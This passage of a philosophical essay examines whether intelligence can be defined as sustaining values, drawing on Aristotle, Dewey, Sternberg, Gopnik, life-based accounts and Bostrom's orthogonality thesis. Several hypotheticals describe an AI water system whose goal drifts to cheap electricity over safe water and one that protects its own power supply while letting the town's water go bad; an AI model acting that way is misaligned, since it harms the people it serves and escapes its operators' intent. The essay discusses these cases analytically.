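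In a reply to the commentary, a reader argues that a machine might fully understand what people meant and still not act on it, just as people can discover that their parents wanted them to want something else without changing what they want. Common sense about other people's values is therefore not enough to sustain them.

### Three meanings of "sustain"

A doctor who cares as much about keeping patients' records private at sixty as at thirty has sustained a value in the sense of *holding the same values*. This is a fact about the doctor, so it remains true even if a burglar takes the records.

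Whether someone is *keeping valued things in existence* depends on what happens in the world. A caretaker may think the doctor's concern for privacy is silly, but they still keep the records private if they lock the records room every night.

*Carrying values into new conditions* means working out what they require when circumstances change. Once the clinic moves its records onto a computer network, a locked room does little to protect them. The doctor has to reinterpret privacy, perhaps as a matter of passwords and rules about who may search the files. *Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025) describes an idea as including the concepts someone has now, their history, and the more suitable concepts that will later take over the same role. On this account, the lock and the password play the same role, so a doctor who switches from one to the other hasn't abandoned privacy.

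tsvibt advises against drawing the boundaries of an idea such as "values" too early, because its future concepts are still unsettled. That is a drawback of this account for anyone who wants a definition that meets Carnap's criterion of exactness.

The three meanings also require different tests. A researcher could check whether the doctor's values stayed the same by repeating the same interview every few years, and whether the records stayed private by counting leaks. Neither test would show how well the doctor can reinterpret privacy unless the clinic faced a new situation during the study.

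### Whose values?

If a system's own values are the ones that count, the water company's software may have done well. It came to treat cheap electricity as what mattered and protected it skilfully. The town's residents would call this a failure because they would judge the software by their own values.

"What the users value" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes AI that aligns with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Suppose a smoker tells a shopping assistant to order the usual cigarettes. The instruction is to buy that brand, but the intention may allow a similar brand if the shop has run out. The smoker's past purchases reveal a preference for a packet a day. If fully informed and thinking clearly, the smoker might prefer to quit, which would also serve the smoker's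 interest in staying healthy. Moral values might also take into account the people who breathe the smoke. An assistant could therefore follow the smoker's instructions reliably for years while failing to serve the smoker's interests.

Programmers have long tried to get machines to follow intentions. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a command on an old computer that tried to guess what users had intended when they typed something that produced an error. It was right surprisingly often, but it only had to interpret a mistyped command. An assistant serving the smoker's ideal preferences would have to predict what the smoker would think under conditions that may never occur.

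A definition could instead count only values that are actually good. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes five values based on what human existence requires: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth. The paper offers them as targets for AI developers, not as part of a definition of intelligence. People who accept all five could still disagree about whether a town with a limited budget would sustain more of value by spending it on flood defences or on a school, and they couldn't settle the disagreement from the list alone.

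### A forest with two managers

Sustaining something is different from producing a lot of it. In an invented example, a town owns a forest, and the town's sawmill will close for good if it gets less than 3,000 tonnes of timber in any year. One manager proposes heavy felling and another steady felling. The table gives the yields over ten years in thousands of tonnes.

| | Heavy felling | Steady felling |
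|---|---|---|
| Each year, years 1–5 | 10 | 4 |
| Each year, years 6–10 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 40 |
| Lowest year | 0 | 4 |

Heavy felling wins on the total, but only steady felling keeps the yield at 3 or more every year.

It is tempting to say that the total simply covers too short a period. After 13 years, steady felling would be ahead by 52 to 50. But a longer period doesn't help if the scorer discounts the future. Suppose each year's timber counts for 10% less than the previous year's:

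heavy felling = 10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) ≈ 40.95

steady felling = 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40

Heavy felling now scores higher than steady felling, even if the steady felling continues forever. Anyone who wants the sawmill to stay open has to include that in the standard, because adding up more years doesn't guarantee it.

A minimum is a crude standard, though. It doesn't distinguish a steady 3 from a steady 4, and a policy that yields 20 in nine years and 2.9 in the tenth fails it. The town would be foolish to reject that policy if it could store timber. A minimum makes most sense where a gap does permanent damage, as it does to this sawmill.

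The example also covers only what happens to the valued thing, not what anyone values. A manager who cuts trees slowly out of laziness gets the same result as one who does so out of concern for the town.

### Is sustaining value just another goal?

Steady felling ranks higher once someone chooses a standard that favours it, and a defender of the action-based definition can raise this as an objection. The derivation below illustrates the objection with the same invented forest and is not a published proof.

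1. Let y(t) be the yield in year t. Let the reward R be 1 if y(t) ≥ 3 in every year from 1 to 10, and 0 otherwise.
2. Then R = 0 for heavy felling and R = 1 for steady felling.
3. An agent that maximises the expected value of R picks the policy most likely to keep the yield at 3 or more in every year.
4. Being good at sustaining the yield is therefore the same as being good at achieving the goal that R describes, and the action-based definition already counts success at goals.

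The same argument applies to anything of value whose survival an observer can check, because the observer can write a reward that equals 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. The forest example also fits Legg and Hutter's formula, which requires that the total reward never exceed 1, because the only reward is a 1 given at the end of year ten. Legg and Hutter treat several rival definitions in a similar way. One defines intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge someone possesses. They reply that an agent may need knowledge to do well in some environments, but that information it can't use is merely data.

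The reduction succeeds for the forest example because the reward is short, makes sense to the town, and could have been written before either manager began work. One might object that the same reduction would work for anything, since even a falling stone maximises some utility function, but the stone's function exists only because someone wrote it to match what the stone did.

The two definitions still aren't equivalent. The forest is one of infinitely many environments in Legg and Hutter's sum, so an agent could score very well overall and yet ruin the forest. Someone could keep the action-based formula but give most of the weight to preservation goals, which would rank agents differently and make the value-sustaining definition a special case of the action-based one. Anyone who thinks sustaining values is a different kind of ability has to add a condition that the reward R leaves out.

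### Counting only good values

The definition could require that the values be good. An agent that sustained a protection racket would then show no intelligence by doing so, even though a reward could describe its goal. But nobody could measure intelligence without first settling what is good, and "intelligent but dangerous" would become a contradiction. This requirement would also make the orthogonality thesis false by definition, but we would learn nothing from that about which machines engineers can build.

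Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, avoids this problem by distinguishing cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal, so Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. He allows that a clever bad man may calculate correctly and get what he set out to get, but says that the man "will have got for himself a great evil".

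Aristotle thinks reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and that vice stops people from seeing that premise correctly. He therefore isn't simply adding moral approval to a neutral skill. In his view, pleasure and pain can destroy a judgement about how to act, though not someone's grasp of the angles of a triangle. He takes the Greek word for temperance, *sophrosune*, to mean that it preserves practical wisdom. This is an early account of sustaining values, in the sense of holding on to them, and of what puts them at risk.

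He also points out that in an art, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs by accident, but with practical wisdom, erring on purpose is worse. A father who deliberately loses a chess game to please his daughter is still a good player. An engineer who knowingly lets a town's water go bad may also still be a good engineer, but lacks practical wisdom.

Aristotle's distinction only partly supports defining intelligence as sustaining values. People call some criminals intelligent, so the modern word is closer to what he called cleverness, and he saw no need to make good ends part of cleverness. His claim that the wicked can't see the right end also assumes that a right end exists. But he does give a reason to think that holding on to a good end takes understanding as well as willpower.

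Defenders of the condition can reply that leaving values out is also a choice. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of common assumptions about AGI, argues that treating intelligence as purely instrumental already involves values. People have to decide whether they want completely subservient machines or machines that help them work out which goals are worth pursuing. This is a good point about what to build, but it doesn't show that the second kind of machine is more intelligent, since people could prefer it for other reasons.

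### Requiring the agent's own values

The values must also belong to the agent. A manager who keeps the forest going only for a bonus would be sustaining the town's values, not the manager's own. This condition keeps the values-based definition from reducing to Legg and Hutter's version of the action-based one, because their reward always comes from the environment. The values-based definition could still reduce to Russell's version, which judges an entity by whether it is likely to get what it wants and so covers a manager who wants the forest to survive.

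The condition also requires some way to tell which values are an agent's own. In a 2016 note summarised in Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he answers that having a goal is a property of a system's interaction with an observer, and that we should say a system has a goal when doing so helps us understand its behaviour. The alignment researcher Alex Flint reads Dennett more strongly, as denying that anything is or isn't an agent in itself, and thinks the point is most powerful when people apply it to themselves.

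If that is right, "its own values" can't mark a sharp boundary between sustaining values and merely producing a result, because two observers could describe the same system differently. Such descriptions can still be useful. The people who ran the water system would have predicted its behaviour better by assuming that it wanted cheap electricity than by assuming that it wanted safe water. But on this condition they would have to say that it sustained its values, and most people who like the value-sustaining definition want to say the opposite.

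### Requiring values to survive learning

The remaining condition is that an agent's values last while the agent changes. Legg and Hutter's agents can learn, but the rule that turns an agent's history into its next action stays fixed, and nothing in the environment can rewrite it. Flint, in *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, objects to the general view that every intelligent system runs an unchanging algorithm that exchanges observations and actions with the world outside. Real machines are part of the world, so engineers can retrain them, and some can edit their own instructions.

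A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a company retrains its forest-management system once a year, and each retraining has a 5% chance of replacing its goal with another. The chance that the original goal survives ten retrainings is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A test of forestry skill in year one would not reveal the 40% chance that the system's goal won't last. Cutting the risk to 1% a year would raise the goal's chance of survival to about 90% without improving the system's forestry skill.

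Some researchers have tried to treat agents as part of the world while keeping the action-based approach. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure that combines Legg's work with Russell's bounded optimality and extends both with more realistic assumptions. A defender of the reduction can do something similar by redefining the reward so that it is 1 only if the forest survives and the system is still trying to protect it in year ten. Sustaining values through change is then also a goal, though an unusual one, because it refers to the agent's future state as well as the forest's.

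The condition picks out an ability that the original reward missed, but it is hard to apply because someone has to decide when a changed value is still the same value. If the manager starts planting oak instead of pine, the purpose is probably the same. If the manager sells the land and puts the money into a school, the manager might say the aim was always the town's welfare. Accepting every such explanation would count any change as continuity, but rejecting them all would penalise learning.

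### A system that never learns

Defining intelligence strictly as keeping the same values has an awkward result, because systems that never learn would be among the best examples of it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will never change its own setting to 18, and a list of commandments carved in stone is more constant than any person's values.

Defenders of the definition don't have to accept that, because its other meanings require more than stability. The stone tablet can't keep anything in existence or work out how a rule about oxen applies to cars. The thermostat does keep a room warm, but when the boiler breaks it goes on sending the same signal. The definition therefore has to require sustaining values as conditions change, and it has to include the learning needed to cope with the change. Meeting that requirement depends largely on the ability to act well in novel situations, which the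 action-based definition already describes.

*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) raises a deeper version of the objection. It describes identity as a set of variables that stay within a certain range, and says that regulated values resist change by definition. But it argues that values emerge in an ongoing process, much as buyers and sellers in a market arrive at a price that none of them had fixed in advance. A theory that covers only the protection of existing values would not explain how an intelligent being comes to have them.

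The American philosopher John Dewey made revising ends central to intelligence. In his essay *The Need for A Recovery of Philosophy*, published in *Creative intelligence* (Dewey, Moore and colleagues, 1917), he wrote that the function of mind is "to project new and more complex ends". He argued that action serving a fixed end may become very efficient but can claim no other merit, and he called such action mechanical even if the end is the will of God. This criticism applies to the action-based definition whenever someone else supplies the goal, and equally to a value-sustaining definition that treats today's values as final.

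Dewey's reason comes from biology. A living thing depends on surroundings that only partly support it, so it has to keep altering them in its own favour. Any balance it reaches is precarious because the surroundings keep changing. He says that trying to preserve the happy moment when everything goes our way is the one thing doomed to fail. If a beetle killed the forest's pines in year six, a manager committed to 3,000 tonnes of pine a year could only fail from then on. One who asked what the timber was for might change the end as well as the means, by planting other trees and helping the sawmill's workers find a living from visitors while the trees grow.

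Dewey's view needs some limit, or every change of goal would count as intelligence, including the one made by the water company's system. He offers a standard of sorts, that intelligence should forecast which future possibilities are desirable and which are undesirable, but he doesn't say how to settle disagreements about what is desirable. Flint's suggestion that becoming wiser often means discovering something within yourself that doesn't make sense and finding a way to resolve it could help. The forest manager faced such a conflict, because the old target had stopped serving the people it was for. The water system had learned nothing that counted against safe water, so its new priority looks like goal drift rather than a revision.

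## Who has argued that intelligence includes care or survival, and why?

Dewey thought intelligence must involve revising one's ends because living things depend on surroundings that keep changing. Several recent writers also base their accounts on living things, but they include care or survival in their definitions of intelligence. They disagree about what has to survive and whether a machine could be intelligent in their sense.

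### Stress, care and the cognitive light cone

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) define *stress* as the gap between an agent's present state and the state that would be best for it. *Care* is concern for relieving stress, and *intelligence* is the degree to which an agent can find and seek that relief. The agent doesn't have to feel distressed, so Russell's bacterium is under stress whenever it has too little sugar.

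The group, which includes a scholar of Buddhism, an AI researcher and the biologist Michael Levin, compares agents by the scale of their goals. An agent's "cognitive light cone" is the boundary, in space and time, of the largest goals it can pursue. A bacterium's cone is tiny because it manages only the sugar around it, with little memory or ability to predict. A dog's is larger, but a dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. A human's can extend beyond their lifetime, as when someone plants an oak for their grandchildren.

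An agent's cone of care contains what it can care about, which may differ from what it can bring about. A chess player who has lost both rooks and the queen but still plans a checkmate with them cares about a position they cannot reach. A beginner who is a few moves from checkmate may not see it, so the checkmate is outside the beginner's cone of care even though the beginner could reach it.

The evidence that larger selves have larger goals comes from cells. Neighbouring cells can connect through channels called gap junctions, which pass molecules directly between them. If an injury sets off a burst of calcium that spreads through these channels, nothing in the calcium shows where it started, so each cell responds as if the injury were its own. A cell that harms its neighbour soon harms itself, so connected cells cooperate. Together they can build a hand with the right number of fingers,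 a goal that no single cell can represent. Doctor and colleagues describe cancer as a failure of these connections, after which cells may go back to multiplying for themselves and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings.

They argue that something similar can happen between whole agents. An agent that monitors its own stress could use the same machinery to respond to the stress of others. It would then be trying to improve more states, so its cone would grow, and on their account its intelligence would grow too. The extreme case is the bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who vows to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, everywhere and at all times.

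The cells show that connected agents can pursue larger goals than separate ones, but they are weaker evidence about compassion. Unlike a connected cell, which can't escape its neighbour's injury, a person can usually walk past a stranger in trouble unharmed.

Doctor and colleagues say that simply making the bodhisattva vow takes someone's sphere of concern from finite to infinite, but they accept that a new bodhisattva will go on much as before. They draw this as a small physical cone inside a limitless cone of care. If the size of the cone of care were the measure of intelligence, a well-meaning but incompetent person would outrank a brilliant surgeon who thinks only about her patients. Their definition avoids this if "capacity" means being able to act on one's concern, but then caring about more isn't enough to make anyone more intelligent, because caring doesn't itself provide that ability.

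They also consider whether an evil agent could have an equally large cone, such as someone who vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for personal pleasure. They argue that this vow is smaller than it looks, because one person's wants are limited and predictable, while a bodhisattva has to learn what every being needs. Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture, is a harder case because he wants nothing for himself and tries only to stop all beings from awakening. They reply that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which takes less measuring and changing than helping everyone flourish.

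This reply isn't convincing, because keeping things as they are is easy only when nobody is trying to change them. If billions of beings are looking for ways to awaken, Māra has to anticipate all of them. The reply also creates a problem for defining intelligence as sustaining values, because it ranks preserving something below transforming it.

Doctor and colleagues apply their account to machines as well as living things. When engineers train a program to recognise cats, a "loss function" measures how far its answers are from the correct ones, and training reduces the distance. Doctor and colleagues treat this as a close analogue of stress. Many AI systems can't keep themselves running, and for those the researchers suggest considering the machine and its human maintainers as one system. A follow-up paper, *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023), says the same feedback loop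 of stress, care and intelligence applies equally to biological, technological and hybrid systems.

But a machine could reduce its stress without improving anything. If the water company's system aims for 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre and measures 0.2, it can close the gap by adding chlorine or by lowering the target to 0.2. Doctor and colleagues want agents to enlarge their goals, not shrink them, and they acknowledge that targets change. Like Dewey, they would still need a rule for telling revision from goal drift.

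### Problems that matter to someone

The philosopher Evan Thompson thinks a loss function only describes a problem that a machine's engineers have, and doesn't give the machine a problem of its own. Nautilus magazine's *What Is Intelligence?* (October 2025) describes the gathering where he explained this view. Marcelo Gleiser, a cosmologist at Dartmouth College, had invited scientists and writers to Tuscany to look for a new definition of intelligence. Gleiser thought the usual definition, skill at reasoning towards particular ends, had helped people pursue endless growth on a finite planet.

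Thompson said that living intelligence is less about solving problems than about defining them. Living things have problems because they have to keep themselves alive. They do this through autopoiesis, the process by which a cell or organism continually rebuilds itself by interacting with the world. A lack of food is a problem for a fox because the fox will die without it, whereas a chess program runs just as well after losing a game. In Thompson's view, an AI isn't built out of the consequences of its own actions, so nothing matters to it and nothing can be a problem for it.

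Bruiger (2021) takes a similar view in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*: "Biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive." He admits that this sounds trivial. He holds it because people formed their ideas of intelligence from experience with organisms, and he thinks a concept separated from biology could cover almost anything. He also points out that a trainer can reward an animal only because the animal already has needs and preferences. A reward makes no difference to a machine unless the machine values it, and he thinks value can come only from consequences that matter to the system itself.

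Bruiger concludes that an AI that isn't an artificial organism has no intelligence of its own, only that of the people who made it, just as a guided missile has only its makers' goals. This is plausible for a program that follows steps its designers worked out, but much less so for GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, since no one at OpenAI had a proof to build in. The designers deserve credit for making a system that could find one, as a teacher deserves credit for a gifted pupil, but we don't conclude that the pupil's intelligence belongs to the teacher.

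Thompson's claim is harder to dismiss, because he can grant that the machine found the proof but say that mathematicians supplied the problem. Still, it is possible to solve a problem that belongs to someone else, as an accountant does when she sorts out a client's taxes. Thompson could answer that the accountant, as a living being, knows what it is for something to matter. That would be a reason to deny that machines understand why a problem is worth solving, but not to deny that they can solve it, and many people would call that ability intelligence.

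### Do life-based accounts exclude AI by definition?

Both accounts exclude present AI systems, however well they score on tests, because these systems don't maintain themselves. The accounts don't exclude every possible machine. Bruiger says an artificial organism would have to write its own program and to produce and repair its own body, which might require parts that can repair and reconfigure themselves, as cells do. Natural organisms evolved these abilities over countless generations of individuals that lived and died, and he thinks an equivalent process for robots would mean destroying generations of robot bodies.

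This makes self-maintenance a better condition than requiring living cells, since an engineer could check whether a machine met it. But Bruiger advises against building a machine that maintains itself. He says a slave's goal is to live, however devoted the slave is to a master, and an artificial agent would be no different. He recommends powerful tools that stay under human control, and notes that a self-driving car needs to be reliable but doesn't need a stake in the journey. A water company that follows his advice should therefore prefer a system that, by his definition, has no intelligence of its own.

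Survival is also a poor way to compare intelligences. Bruiger says that all living things are successful by definition, and therefore intelligent, so his definition doesn't distinguish a person's intelligence from that of moss. He adds that the benefits of more general intelligence outweigh its drawbacks only where conditions keep changing. This sensibly explains why some species evolved larger brains, but it relies on an idea of general intelligence that can't be defined by survival alone.

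### A wider idea of life

Agüera y Arcas (2025), an AI researcher at Google, also starts from life but reaches the opposite conclusion about machines. He builds on the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a physical thing could copy itself. Von Neumann reasoned that an organism must contain instructions for building itself and a device that reads them and assembles the parts. If the instructions also describe that device, and something copies them, the organism can reproduce. Biologists later found that DNA carries the instructions and that cell structures called ribosomes do the assembling.

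A device of this kind is a general-purpose computer that works on molecules instead of symbols, so Agüera y Arcas concludes that life is a form of computation. Function is what matters in a computation, and different materials can carry out the same function. Human cells, for example, make the energy-carrying molecule ATP by one route when oxygen is plentiful and by another during hard exercise, and the rest of the body can use ATP from either. He also accepts the Turing test as a test of intelligence.

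Von Neumann's reasoning shows that anything that builds copies of itself has to compute, but it doesn't follow that everything that computes, such as a pocket calculator, is alive.

Agüera y Arcas counts the whole network of people, organisms and technology as life, and sees AI as its latest development. Although a cochlear implant, which does the work of an inner ear, can't grow, heal or reproduce, he points out that a kidney can't do so on its own either. There are still more cochlear implants this year than last, because people and other machines keep making them. People also depend on machines, since modern cities couldn't feed their populations without tractors, trucks and pumps.

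A hammer also has a function, and factories make more hammers every year. If belonging to a network that reproduces is enough for life, a hammer is alive too, so belonging to one can't be what makes an AI intelligent. To show that an AI is intelligent, Agüera y Arcas needs his other argument, which is about what the machine can do. He argues that an assistant can't be helpful without modelling the person it is talking to, including how that person sees the assistant. He thinks intelligence grew in animals largely because they had to model others who were modelling them. The same ability allows deception, but he considers cooperation the more important result.

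The network may not be sustaining itself, either. Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at Gleiser's gathering, compared human technology with the early history of life. About 2.4 billion years ago, photosynthetic organisms filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to most life at the time. A mass extinction and an ice age followed. Life later evolved ways to use oxygen, and the ozone layer that formed from it blocked harmful radiation. Frank thinks the living world now helps regulate the conditions it depends on, and he calls this a kind of intelligence, though not consciousness. Technology, by contrast, degrades the conditions it needs to survive, he said.

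Frank's example can also count against treating survival as a sign of intelligence. Life very nearly poisoned itself, and its recovery may owe as much to luck as to any capacity for regulation.

### Sternberg's adaptive intelligence

A worry similar to Frank's about technology led the psychologist Robert Sternberg to a new definition of intelligence. Psychologists have long described intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment, and Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, asks how a species could be getting more intelligent while it damages the environment it has to live in. During the decades of the Flynn effect, while IQ scores were rising, people changed the climate, built nuclear weapons and overused antibiotics until some of them stopped working. He also cites air pollution, which contributes to about 4.2 million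 deaths a year.

He argues that IQ tests measure something other than *adaptive intelligence*, which he defines as intelligence that serves biological adaptation. For humans, this adaptation always takes place within a culture. Behaviour that endangers the survival of the species, or of one's own descendants, counts against adaptive intelligence, however clever it is.

For Sternberg, adaptation includes changing oneself to fit the surroundings, *shaping* the surroundings to suit oneself, and *selecting* new ones. This answers the objection that defining intelligence as adaptation would make cockroaches highly intelligent because they have existed for about 300 million years. Cockroaches do little shaping or selecting. But the idea still extends well beyond animals with brains. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* uses Sternberg's work to argue that plants are intelligent.

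One objection is that greed and short-term thinking explain pollution better than a lack of intelligence does. Suppose ten people fish the same lake. An extra net earns its owner 5 but reduces future catches by 10, and the ten share that loss equally.

one owner adds a net: 5 − 1 = +4 for that owner

all ten add a net: 5 − 10 = −5 for each owner

Each owner does better by adding a net, whatever the others do, but when all ten add one, they all end up worse off. They could all understand this and still add nets, because they have no agreement not to. Sternberg would call the result adaptively unintelligent, but it is hard to say that any one owner acted unintelligently.

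Sternberg also answers critics who say that saving the species is a matter of values, not intelligence. He says that choosing to test people on number series reflects values too, and that it is strange to treat that skill as more relevant to intelligence than the ability to prevent a disaster. He is right that every test reflects someone's view of what matters. But a number series has the same answer whether or not the test-taker wants to help humanity, while his standard marks people down for how they use their ability.

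His appeal to biology is weaker. He says that evolutionary biologists study adaptation in groups such as species and pay little attention to individuals. But most of them explain adaptations by the advantages they give to individuals or their genes, and a trait can spread even if it harms the species. Someone can still judge intelligence by its effect on humanity's survival, but evolutionary theory doesn't require it.

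*Neuroenergetics and “General Intelligence”* (2020) defends *g* on Sternberg's own terms. It agrees that culture determines what counts as adapting well, but argues that similar resources, such as the brain's capacity to produce energy, help people adapt almost anywhere. On this view, *g* is an acceptable estimate of how well someone has adapted in a culture that relies on words and numbers. That may be true of individuals, but it doesn't address Sternberg's worry about a society of well-adapted people who are ruining their surroundings.

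### Attempts to measure adaptive intelligence

IQ tests score people relative to one another. In *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment*, Sternberg, Chowkase and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong approach for adaptive intelligence, because someone who pollutes less than the neighbours may still pollute far too much. They propose scoring people against a fixed standard. One sample question asks what the world needs to do now about climate change, and why. Expert judges would rate the answer for creativity, analysis, practicality and wisdom.

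The standard for wisdom comes from Sternberg's balance theory. A wise solution serves the common good by balancing one's own interests, other people's interests and larger interests, such as a community's, over both the short and long term. Positive ethical values guide this balancing. A town deciding whether to close a polluting factory, for example, would have to weigh this year's wages against its children's health, and might pay to retrain the workers.

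Sternberg and colleagues anticipate the objection that this should be called competence, not intelligence. They reply that the founders of the field defined intelligence as adaptation. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* (2021), another of Sternberg's papers, reports that several contributors to a 1921 symposium named adaptation as the purpose of intelligence. However, naming the purpose of intelligence doesn't define it. For example, the heart's purpose is to keep an animal alive, but a doctor can measure how well a heart pumps without considering whether its owner lives sensibly.

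They also admitted that their choice of topics might be biased towards richer countries. They took 40 priorities from United Nations lists and counted how often related keywords appeared in eight outlets, six of them American newspapers. Health, children, food, water and population ranked highest. They reported no test results in the paper and said that no fully developed test of adaptive intelligence existed.

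Sternberg, Soleimani Dashtaki and Baydil (2024) tested a related questionnaire in *An Empirical Test of the Concept of the Adaptively Intelligent Attitude*. They asked students at a selective American university how often various statements applied to them, analysed answers from 187 students, and cut the questionnaire from 37 items to 28. Its reliability was 0.76, which is acceptable. Scores correlated in the 0.50s with a wisdom questionnaire and in the 0.40s with measures of critical thinking and enjoyment of thinking. More dogmatic students scored lower. Scores did not correlate significantly with grades or with the SAT and ACT, two college entrance tests, and correlated only weakly with one of two short reasoning tests.

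The researchers had predicted this pattern because they think attitudes govern how people use their abilities. But the two may still be related. These students averaged 717 and 744 out of 800 on the two parts of the SAT, and the narrow range of scores may have hidden a correlation. The questionnaire also relied on self-reports, and its scores rose somewhat with a measure of the wish to look good. The researchers call the study a prologue to validating the questionnaire.

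If the pattern holds up, it may support Sternberg's critics more than it supports him. An attitude that varies independently of reasoning ability looks like a separate quality, and the paper itself says that someone could have high intelligence and choose to use it poorly.

Sternberg's definition is about a species with descendants, so it doesn't apply directly to software. Someone could adapt it by asking whether a machine helps humanity survive. The proposed test would be a poor way to find out, because a language model can write a thoughtful, balanced essay about climate change, and the essay wouldn't show judges how the model would act if it ran a power station.

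### Passing values on

Sternberg asks whether people are preserving a world for the next generation. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik, a psychologist who denies that general intelligence exists, describes an "intelligence of care" that parents, grandparents, teachers and others use to raise children and prepare them to live in that world. These caregivers have to raise independent people who share their values but can also change or reject them.

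Gopnik argues that each generation meets a slightly different world from the last, so it needs some different goals and norms. Carers pass on what earlier generations learned and give children a protected place to explore and invent. This takes skill, including working out what a child understands. In her account, a father looking after a baby extends his own interests to include the baby's. He expects nothing comparable in return, so care differs from a bargain in which independent parties trade favours.

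She applies this to the problem of making an AI's goals match human ones. She thinks that a truly intelligent system would notice when the world had changed and its goals should change too, and that programmers can't guarantee the result in advance. Parents already face this problem with their children. She says that if independent AI systems ever arrive, we will have to care for them and help them form their own goals.

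A parent has advantages that an AI developer lacks. Children share their parents' biology, including needs for food, company and affection. They also grow slowly, and one rebellious teenager can do only limited damage. An AI system might share none of those needs, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Gopnik doesn't claim to have a method for raising machines, and she says only that human values have served the whole community "by and large" and "at least, so far". Her comparison is more useful as an account of what sustaining values would involve. If carers count as successful only when children copy their values exactly, the children will be badly prepared for a world that has changed.

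### Nourishing relationships

Yuria Celidwen, an Indigenous scholar of Nahua and Maya descent from Chiapas, Mexico, also described intelligence as care when she spoke at Gleiser's gathering. When she was a child, a teacher told her that she wasn't very intelligent, and she asked her father what intelligence was. He said that his people think of it as the way they nourish their relationships, so the better someone is at caring for other people, animals, plants and the elements of the Earth, the more intelligent that person is. Celidwen gave the example of her grandmother, who had barely a year of schooling but understood the birds, the wind and the water, and knew when to plant and harvest.

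Because it includes the grandmother's knowledge, this definition covers more than kindness. A farmer who loves a field but plants at the wrong time will not nourish it. Sternberg makes a related point about Yup'ik children in Alaska, who can drive a dog sled for many miles between villages in winter with no obvious landmarks. He says most of their teachers would die on the same journey. Ordinary intelligence tests don't measure skills like these.

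The father's definition is hard to apply when relationships conflict. A shepherd who protects a flock from wolves cares for the sheep but harms the wolves, and the definition gives no way to weigh one relationship against another. It also implies that a reclusive mathematician who neglects everyone is unintelligent, which few people would accept. One reply is to consider the health of the whole system instead of each relationship. Nautilus describes the group as moving towards this view, in which intelligence is something people take part in, not something they have. But this view makes it hard to say how intelligent any particular person is.

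It can also be hard to know what another living thing needs. Monica Gagliano, an ecologist at the gathering, described an experiment in which spruce trees in the Dolomites began to synchronise their electrical signals, the oldest first, 14 hours before a solar eclipse. She took this as a sign that old trees remember past eclipses and warn the younger ones. As Nautilus notes, the sample was too small to support that. Peter Tse, a neuroscientist, objected that nobody can know what other animals think or want, let alone plants. His doubt is reasonable for trees but goes too far for animals. If a dog barks at a closed door and runs out when someone opens it, that is fairly good evidence that it wanted to go out.

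The father's definition could apply to a machine. A system that kept a river healthy for the fish and the farmers would be nourishing relationships in a practical sense, whether or not it felt anything for them. Thompson would reply that the relationships mattered only to the fish and the farmers. Celidwen's story leaves open whether taking care of something requires feeling concern for it.

### What each proposal would sustain

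The proposals use different meanings of "sustain", and they differ even more over whose values count.

| Proposal | What continues | Meaning of "sustain" | Whose values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and colleagues | States that relieve stress | Keeping valued things in existence, while enlarging what one values | The agent's, ideally widened to include every sentient being's |
| Thompson; Bruiger | The organism itself | Keeping a valued thing in existence | The organism's own |
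| Agüera y Arcas | A network of life and technology | Keeping valued things in existence | Those of the parts, which depend on one another |
| Sternberg | Humanity and the world it needs | Keeping valued things in existence | The common good, including future people's |
| Gopnik | A culture's values, in altered form | Carrying values into new conditions | The carers' at first, then the children's |
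| Celidwen's father | Healthy relationships | Keeping valued things in existence | Those of people, other living things and the Earth |

None of them defines intelligence as keeping the same values. The bodhisattva's vow comes closest because it is a lasting commitment, but the bodhisattva still has to keep learning what other beings need.

The last column matters most for a machine. Suppose the water company's system learned to protect its own power supply and repair its own hardware, but let the town's water go bad. It would have become more intelligent by Bruiger's standard, but less intelligent by Sternberg's or that of Celidwen's father.

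## Can a highly intelligent agent have any values at all?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that we should not assume intelligent agents will have good values. If he is right, it is harder to defend defining intelligence as sustaining good values. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent.

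### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so his thesis concerns the action-based definition. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

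His main argument is that an agent can search for good plans in the service of any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly promise to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without the money.

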